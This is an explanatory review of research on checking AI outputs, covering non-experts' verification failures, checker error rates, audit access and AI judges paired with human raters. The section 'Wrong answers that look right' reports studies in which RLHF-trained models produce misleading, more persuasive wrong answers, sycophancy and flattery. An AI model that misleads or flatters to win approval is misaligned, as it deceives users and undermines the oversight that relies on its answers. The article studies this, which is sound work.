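# Checking AI outputs: why non-experts struggle, and whether a second AI system can do it

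## What it takes to check an AI output

Checking an AI output means deciding whether to accept something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a piece of advice. The checker can be a person, another AI system or an ordinary computer program. The difficulty depends a good deal on who asked. A tax lawyer who asks a chatbot a tax question can judge much of the reply from memory. A non-expert, who usually asks because they don't know the subject, could neither have produced the answer nor judged it from their own knowledge.

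Medical advice shows the difficulty. In a randomised trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having an illness described to them and decide what to do. Some consulted a chatbot built on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text and writes replies. Two of them typed very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

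With medical training or a scan, the person in the dark room could tell that the advice was wrong. Rereading the reply would not help, because rest is sensible advice for most headaches and nothing in the wording marks this headache as the exception. Seeing the other participant's reply would help a little, because the two contradict each other and at least one must be wrong, but a non-expert still couldn't tell which. Unlike a patient at home, the researchers could tell because they had ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system being checked. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do, and four others, who had not seen those answers, had listed the conditions worth considering.

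### Three questions that people run together

The patient wants to know whether this answer is correct. A hospital considering the chatbot for its website needs to know whether the system is reliable on questions of this kind. A regulator or a journalist may ask whether the maker's claims about the system are true, such as claims about its test scores or training data. "It passed the medical exam, so I can trust what it told me" relies on two unsafe inferences, from the maker's claim to general reliability and from general reliability to the correctness of a single answer.

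Bean and colleagues tested whether a model's exam scores predict how reliable it is when people use it. They gave the same models 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models typically reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it on the matching scenario succeeded. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people working with them did so less than 34.5% of the time. A claim that a model is reliable therefore needs to specify who is asking and how. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher alone, but the researchers note that this wouldn't necessarily mean better results for their users.

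A system's overall reliability doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a person has good reason to expect a right answer but can't tell from that rate whether theirs is one of the five wrong ones.

### Why some answers are cheap to check

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. Someone who has never solved one can confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, whereas checking starts with a candidate answer. In principle, any checker can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes, so the difference lies in the effort of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid that effort is, roughly, the P versus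 NP question, an open problem in computer science. *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws a parallel with memory, where people recognise a name more easily than they recall it.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking one in web research. One of its questions asks for a 1992 video game, identified only by clues about other games in its series. Finding the game takes a long search, but anyone with a candidate can look up the clues one by one. On BrowseComp, a set of such questions, the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 searches on average to find an answer and 18 to check one. The gap was smaller on GAIA, a less demanding set, where GLM-4.5 made 17 searches to find an answer and 11 to check one, and the figures for a second model, K2, were nearly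 equal. Where the gap was wide, extra searches helped more when used for checking. About 100 extra searches to check candidates raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 35.7% to 45%, while 560 to find more candidates raised it only to 40.8%.

Some answers come with a certificate, something extra that makes the answer easy to check. A formal proof is the standard example, since a small program can go through it line by line. Easy checks also exist for less obvious tasks, such as multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers). Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point to a shortcut known as Freivalds' check, which tests a product without repeating the multiplication or trusting whoever did it. To test whether A times B equals C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with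 C times r. A correct product always agrees. A wrong one passes at most half the time, so ten rounds with fresh random columns leave it less than one chance in a thousand. For matrices of a thousand rows and columns, the ten rounds need about 30 million small multiplications, while the schoolbook method of multiplying needs a billion. Zeng and colleagues give matrix multiplication as a task where checking takes as much work as doing, but that is true only if the checker repeats the multiplication.

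There is no short list of conditions that only the right diagnosis meets, so a careful checker has to weigh the alternatives, which is most of what the doctor did to make the diagnosis. With a forecast, the checker must wait for the date, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether "30% likely" was a good estimate.

Some parts of a legal argument are easier to check than others. Checking whether a cited case exists only requires looking it up, but people still skip that step. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a register of British cases involving false citations, confirmed or suspected to come from AI. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 entries, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025, and provisionally attributes 64% of them to people or companies without a lawyer, or to lawyers representing themselves. Checking whether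 a real case supports the argument takes more work. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Because the cases were real, a search for invented ones would have found nothing. Expertise doesn't ensure that someone does the check, since this lawyer had the training to read the cases and didn't.

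Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen when a question has many right answers, because a producer needs only one of them while a checker has to judge whatever answer is given. For example, anyone can produce two networks that differ in structure by drawing one with three links and one with four, but checking whether two large, complicated networks differ in structure can be very laborious. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues note that writing a program may be straightforward, while showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit.

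The evidence mostly suggests that AI systems are better at checking answers than producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions, written in ordinary language, to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But this shows only that they did better than a checker that approved every step, since its score would equal the share of steps that were right. On plain facts, *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work that found no gap between checking and producing for one model, and its own experiments with invented facts find one only at certain levels of exposure to the data.

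Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank kinds of check on eight levels, from formal proof at the top, through software tests, physical experiments and cited sources, to expert judgment and finally the model's own opinion. For each kind, they ask whether passing guarantees truth and whether a system could pass without being right. Expert judgment ranks low because experts can be persuaded. The table follows roughly the same order.

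| Output | What the checker needs | How a wrong one can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in sudoku | The rules; the grid is its own certificate | Careless checking |
| Formal proof | A certificate (the proof) and a program to check it | The formal statement is not quite what the person asked |
| Computer program | Ground truth for test cases; expertise for security | The tests miss the faulty case |
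| Fact or court case with a source | Ground truth on record, and time to read it | The source exists but does not support the claim |
| Diagnosis or legal argument | Expertise; ground truth may come later, from a scan or a ruling | A plausible argument persuades the checker |
| Forecast | Ground truth, which does not exist yet | A bad forecast comes true by luck |
| Maker's statement about its system | Access to the system, and often to the maker's records | The maker chooses what to show |

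### False passes and false alarms

A checker can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a right output that the checker rejects. How far to trust an accepted answer depends on both, and also on how often the system was right to begin with:

P(right | accepted) = P(right) · P(accept | right) / P(accept)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(accept) is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the checker accepts. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 400 answers, 300 are right and 100 are wrong. The checker accepts 285 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so 285 of the 315 accepted answers, or about 90%, are right. The check raises confidence in an accepted answer from 75% to about 90%, but it also rejects 15 right answers.

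If the checker instead accepts nearly everything, 99% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, it passes 297 right answers and 95 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right about 76% of the time, so the check has added almost nothing, though the person who ran it may feel much safer. A check's usefulness depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. In the first example, a right answer was about 3.2 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, and here the ratio is barely above 1.

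The medical trial gives a rough real-world estimate of how well people pick out correct suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots named in conversation, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those on the participants' final lists. If participants chose from the chatbots' suggestions, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct one as a wrong one.

The quality of the system matters as much as the quality of the checker. If the first checker, which accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, is used on a system that is right only a quarter of the time, just 51% of the answers it accepts will be right. This can mislead people who use the same method of checking on hard questions as on easy ones, because the system is right less often on hard questions. Reducing false passes also helps more than reducing false alarms. With the original system, 90% of accepted answers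 were right. Eliminating false alarms would raise that only to 91%, while cutting false passes from 30% to 10% would raise it to about 97%.

Repeating a check catches more errors, but it also makes a correct output more likely to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference organiser who has a schedule from a language model and a claim that nothing in it clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with the records. If there are 40 requirements and one clash, a single check misses it 39 times in 40, so the organiser needs many checks. But people make mistakes, and under the paper's rule one failed check is enough to reject the schedule. Suppose the organiser gets each comparison right 98% of the time and every mistake leads to a rejection. A correct schedule then passes ten checks about 82% of the time, but forty checks only about 45%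 of the time.

The 30% figure is also not a fixed property of the checker, because it describes only the wrong answers the checker has been given so far. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says a good check should be accurate, take few resources and be hard to game, meaning that a system trained to win the checker's approval can't regularly do so with false claims. It finds such checks only in formal domains such as proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Elsewhere, a system trained enough against a human rater or an AI judge will find wrong answers that pass, so the rate of false passes rises after someone has measured it.

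### What access to the system adds

Checking an output depends on ground truth and expertise. Answering questions about the system or its maker also depends on what the maker lets an outsider see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but nothing more. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its internal computations. Outside-the-box access lets them see training data, source code, logs and internal documents.

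Anyone who can use a chatbot has black-box access to it, and a checker who has questions with known answers can use that access to learn a lot about its reliability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. It is less useful for checking a single answer. A user can rephrase the question and ask again, and if the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may share the same mistake. A checker can also use black-box access to test a maker's claim about accuracy, but not to tell whether a high score came from ability or from contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

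White-box access mainly helps an auditor check reliability, because they can search for failures that ordinary questions would rarely trigger. They can also use it to test some of the maker's claims about the model itself. It would not have helped the patient with the headache, because the weights don't show whether a diagnosis is true. It also doesn't usually settle claims about training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the term more broadly, to include source code and the training procedure, but still notes that auditors typically can't see the data.

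Outside-the-box access matters most for checking a maker's claims about how it built and tested a system. It also helps in assessing reliability, because an outsider can use the training data to check whether a test was fair. Published code provides only part of this access. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

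## How people without expertise check AI answers, and where they fail

Most people who use a chatbot see only its replies, which they check with a search engine and what they already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US residents in May 2025. Of these, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check the results, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, and 24% rarely or never.

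They said less about how they checked, and many wrote little more than "yes". A quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The true rate of checking may well be lower than these self-reports suggest, because checking sounds responsible. Some respondents also wanted someone to tell them how to double-check an answer quickly.

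People make mistakes at every step of checking an AI answer. To check one well, they have to notice that it needs checking, pick out the claims it depends on, find evidence about those claims, understand the evidence, and adjust their confidence by the right amount.

### Noticing that a check is needed

Checking an answer only when it looks suspicious works badly for non-experts, because an answer looks suspicious only when it conflicts with something the reader knows. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the advice to lie down in a dark room didn't conflict with anything the user knew. Kelley and colleagues also worry that people who wait for a warning sign will skip the check when the only errors are ones they can't spot. One of their respondents had a better rule of checking whenever the subject was unfamiliar. But that takes time, and other respondents said they used AI to be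 quick, so checking would defeat the purpose.

Some respondents checked at first, then stopped because the answers seemed good. That makes sense if they checked against ground truth, but otherwise experience may teach people very little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 tricky two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

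When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference. Four conversations are not many, and the researchers chose questions that people answer about as accurately as a coin toss would. Still, a chatbot that is wrong four times out of four ought to be much easier to catch than one that is wrong one time in twenty. Participants also tended to rely heavily on the chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of its errors.

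### Picking out the claims that matter

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and often only one or two of them decide whether it is right. Finding those claims is especially hard with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. An agent usually leaves a record of its steps that the user can read afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm familiar with agents.

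In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong figure. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

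The second study gave people finished tasks and tried different ways of summarising the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants judged only 39% of the wrong outputs correctly. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. People who accepted a wrong output often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and often it was. Looking up the youth price is a sensible step in the aquarium task, but the reader can't tell from a flowchart whether the agent found the price or made one up.

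For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the relevant parts of the record, and tested it on work by an agent running on GPT-5. People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original display. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%), and people who accepted a wrong output were more confident about it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The interface may have encouraged misplaced confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's own record, even when the record was wrong.

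Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noticed that participants often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, a person can redo every sum and find no mistakes, yet still have the wrong saving because one price was invented.

### Searching, and understanding what turns up

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when non-experts research an answer. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, a constructed language that few people know.

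For every question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read a long answer written by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and estimated the probabilities again. They knew only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final judgment. To guide their research, one group also received six questions from the same model to look into for each answer.

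Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Although each person had done roughly 16 hours of research, neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time.

The guidance was meant to help people decide what to look up, but much of it was unhelpful. For the 12 questions that the model got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the guidance questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Among those the model had marked as high priority, 55% would. Each set contained at least one useful question, but participants had no good way of knowing which, and many of the guidance questions would have taken a long time to research properly. Among the first 67 participants, the group with guidance did slightly worse than the group without it. Recchia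 and colleagues suggest that some people may have worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking about the answer. The difference did not reappear among the remaining 39 participants.

Finding the right material was often not enough. One participant researching a hearsay question found several exceptions to the rule against hearsay, decided that the evidence met them, and reached the wrong answer. Anyone can find a legal rule with a search engine, but most of a lawyer's training is in deciding whether a rule covers a particular set of facts. Another participant understood parts of a legal question but could not work out the answer, and so "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

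Outside an experiment, many people would ask the chatbot itself about their doubts. This can go wrong even if everything it tells them is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, some of them with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and more confident, and so did one told to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. People who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule came across examples that contradicted their guess, which is what someone checking an answer needs to find.

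### Revising confidence

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, including when the answers were wrong. The research was somewhat informative, since their confidence rose less on wrong answers, but their confidence in those answers should have fallen. Any single search may mislead, but people who weigh evidence correctly will on average become less confident in a wrong answer after researching it.

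The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to anything that contradicts it. The two can work together here when a person assumes the model is right and then looks for material that agrees with it.

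Participants' explanations show how this happened. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. It is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and nobody ever finds anything against a right answer. Finding nothing then raises the chance that the answer is right to about 97% if the search would expose 90% of wrong answers, but only to about 77% if it would expose 10%. Someone who doesn't know what a contradiction would look like is probably closer to the second case. Yet one participant, who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote that they could have put the probability that it was right at 100%.

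In an earlier study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that non-experts could find the right answers by questioning a model, even one that often made mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. When they did consult it, they sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. The same pattern appeared when the study was repeated with a stronger model.

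They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100, and the model gets 75% right, both on those 20 and on the other 80. If the person answers the 20 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 80 right, five more than the model. They do better than the model without finding any errors by examining its answers. This advantage disappears as models improve, because the person knows fewer and fewer things that the model doesn't.

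The transcripts can't prove that people did this. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. The pattern was also missing from the study's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Nobody could have answered those questions from prior knowledge, so any gains on that task must have come from something else.

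Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people talked freely with a model before answering. They scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. According to the paper's extended version, the arguments helped most clearly on questions where the model was wrong. A review of 106 earlier experiments, which they cite, similarly found that when the AI system was better than the person at a task, the two together usually did worse than the system alone.

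The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers, and they think people with expertise might show less bias. The GPT-4 version is also more than three years old. A newer model would surely answer more of these questions correctly, so participants who deferred to it would be right more often, but they would be no better at finding its remaining errors.

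### Wrong answers that look right

The wrong answers described so far were ordinary mistakes, but a system trained to win people's approval may also learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. Many chatbots are trained this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a chatbot's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

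In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes small models' errors harder for people to catch. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge an answer about a long text, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. But on items that the model got wrong both before and after the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task.

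The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers written after RLHF as those written before it. They used the full three minutes for both on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs on the programming task. But the wrong answers had become more convincing. Before RLHF, the argument in a wrong answer might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests. They wrote three to five, and the programs passed them.

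*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the cause. They inspected the code for the reading task and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When the researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the reward rising while accuracy fell.

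They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without the human evaluators. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but object that the original study gives little evidence of how often, or how strongly, this happens in normal training. The study's results with human evaluators still show that people who have a few minutes to check a persuasive wrong answer will often accept it, however the answer came to be persuasive.

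*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some other evidence for the general concern. It reports that RLHF increased the share of responses that received a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one test, RLHF also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). But this test measured language, so its results don't show how many more wrong answers people would accept.

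In experiments by Jones and colleagues, more recent chatbots persuaded people of false answers about as well as true ones, except when participants had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. Flattering the participant was the tactic most closely linked to success. The researchers had told the chatbots which side to argue for, so the results are not evidence about what normal training produces. They do suggest that non-experts can't count on a false argument sounding weaker than a true one.

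### How much expertise helps

A pilot study by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, provides weak evidence that expertise helps people use AI answers well. Participants took a timed test about a business software platform, with an AI assistant available. On the questions where they used the standard version of the assistant, four experts averaged 68% and five novices averaged 49%. The sample was small, and the experts probably knew more of the answers to begin with.

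*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested more directly whether experienced people can catch an AI system's errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons for the same videos and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI system's scores by at least two points, and a viewer could verify 26 of these planted errors from the video alone. Participants knew that the AI system could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

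They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores the system had got right. Bigger errors were easier to catch, but they caught only 55% even when the score was off by four points, the largest error the scale allows. If anything short of disagreement counts as acceptance, a right score was about 1.6 times as likely to be accepted as a planted error. If a system is right 75% of the time, this check would raise the chance that an accepted score is right to about 83%. That is a real improvement, but these people had just watched the video and scored it themselves.

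Scoring first may also have helped them keep to their own judgment. After seeing the system's scores, they changed their own in only 21% of cases where the error was planted and 17% where the system was right. An expert who has already formed a judgment can notice a bad AI score and leave their own alone, but a non-expert who asks a chatbot a question usually has no judgment to fall back on.

These participants were also experts in teaching, but not necessarily in the subject of each video. One video about cell division said that DNA is copied at the start of meiosis, when the cell actually copies it earlier. The AI system pointed out the mistake, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

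Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, worries that fewer people will acquire the expertise to check AI answers. In university mathematics, Osano argues, students learn to judge work largely by doing it, so a student who has never worked through an integral will struggle to tell whether an answer is plausible or to find the mistake in a derivation. If AI does the routine work before students have learned to do it, they may never learn to check it. Osano's advice is to "construct before you delegate" and to hand over only as much work as you can independently verify.

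People had similar fears about calculators, and on the whole mathematical competence did not collapse. Osano replies that students generally learned arithmetic before they relied on calculators, which did sums reliably but left students to set up the problem and write the proof themselves. AI systems produce plausible work at every stage and don't reliably show where they have gone wrong.

Osano bases this argument on research on learning and did not test it on students using AI. Osano also leaves open whether people must learn to do the work before they can check it, or whether that is only how universities have taught mathematics. The answer may depend on the task. A student can check many integrals by differentiating the result, which is usually much easier than integrating. But checking whether a set of equations is a sensible model of an epidemic takes much of the knowledge needed to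 write them.

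## How an AI checker works, and how to divide the checking with a person

Someone who can't judge an AI answer can ask a second AI system to judge it. An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions to decide whether another model's output is correct or good. It receives the question and the output, and sometimes a marking scheme, retrieved documents or a reference answer (an answer already established as correct). It returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two outputs, often with reasons.

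A judge with a reference answer mostly compares two texts, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the ideal judge as one that sticks to the reference it is given. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a scoring tool that makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, because the order can influence the result. Each comparison earns 4 points for an exact match, 2 for a partial match and 0 for none. The tool converts the points to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

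Without a reference answer, the judge has to supply its own standard. One prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has the judge write its own answer first and then compare the other answers with it.

### Checking one sentence fifty times

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built a more elaborate judge and studied how it could share the work with people. The judge checks single sentences from a chatbot's replies, using a search engine and no reference answer. They made it by training Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on demonstrations by skilled human raters.

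To check a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the model first splits it into the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs in a day. It then searches the web until it has enough material and selects quotations relevant to each claim. In the researchers' example, one source puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg, and another puts the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries at 58.8 mg. The model reasons from the quotations to rate each claim, then rates the whole sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

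The model does all this 50 times for each sentence. An ordinary program throws out attempts that break the required format, for example by including a quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the search results. This guards against invented quotations, though a real quotation may still not support the claim. On average, about 33 attempts remain. The majority verdict among them becomes the judge's verdict, and the share that agree with it becomes the judge's confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of about 61%.

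This figure measures how consistently the model reaches the same verdict, so a mistake it makes in every attempt would get a confidence of 100%. The figure was still a fairly good guide in this study, because verdicts with higher confidence were right more often. Everything the researchers did next depends on this pattern, and they warn that other AI judges may not show it.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

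The test set contained 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues used the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking as ground truth, and the AI judge matched it on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 people online who had passed a check of general competence but had no particular skill in fact-checking. Using a search engine, these people individually matched the ground truth 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or so people who rated each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time.

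The people were less accurate than the AI judge overall, but more accurate on the sentences where the judge was least confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the judge's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correctly judged sentences.

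The gain was possible because the judge and the people made partly different mistakes. Both were less accurate on sentences where the judge's confidence was low, but people's accuracy fell less. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new material might be smaller. But the exact value doesn't seem critical, since a range of cut-offs below 74% beat the judge alone.

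Routing by confidence doesn't catch mistakes the judge makes with high confidence. The judge was correct on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, which leaves roughly 125 wrong verdicts that no person would check. Even if people had made no mistakes on their 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### What to show the person

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Each of nine groups saw a different selection from the judge's output, and a tenth group worked unaided, with about 72 participants per group. It was unclear whether any of this would help, because the judge was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was assisting.

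Unaided people were right 67.3% of the time. Showing them the judge's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3% and was the only help that clearly improved it. Search results alone made almost no difference. Showing two AI assessments side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, did not help either.

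The reason is clearer if we split the sentences by whether the judge's verdict was right, regardless of whether people saw it. When the verdict was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations did no harm. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

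People can copy a verdict, and an argument or a confidence figure seems to give them a reason to do so. Verdicts shown with a confidence figure caused over-reliance even without the reasoning, although the figure never exceeded 62% on these sentences. Verdicts alone did not clearly cause over-reliance. People shown only quotations still had to reach their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may also have been accurate and useful when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them, but they didn't test this separately.

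Warnings and money were not enough to stop people from following the judge when it was wrong. Everyone with an assistant had read that it could make mistakes. In a further experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, but people who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict still accepted its errors.

The researchers repeated the quotations experiment with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and combining it with the judge's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall. This is the study's best result, but part of the improvement over the first round's 89.3% may come from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the new experiment.

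A later round supports that suspicion. By then unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the doubtful sentences to unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, and routing them to people with quotations gave 90.5%, so the quotations no longer helped much. Showing people the judge's full output with its confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

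Practised raters had probably become better at finding evidence for themselves, so the judge's quotations added little. Its verdicts on these sentences were as unreliable as before, and deferring to them could now reduce raters' accuracy more because they did better alone. An organisation that copies this arrangement would therefore have to keep measuring how well it works as its staff gain experience and as it replaces the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and people would probably outperform a newer judge on fewer sentences. Those might not be the sentences on which the newer judge reports low confidence.

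### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Routing improves the verdicts on individual outputs. A hospital or company may instead want to know how often a system is right overall, and an AI judge can mark thousands of the system's answers cheaply. But if the judge accepts 80% of them, the system's accuracy isn't necessarily 80%, because the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

If the judge's error rates are known, the true figure can be worked out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Let q be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, a the share of right answers that it accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If t is the system's true accuracy, the accepted answers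 consist of a share a of the right ones and a share 1 − r of the wrong ones:

q = a · t + (1 − r) · (1 − t)

Rearranging this gives the true accuracy:

t = (q + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

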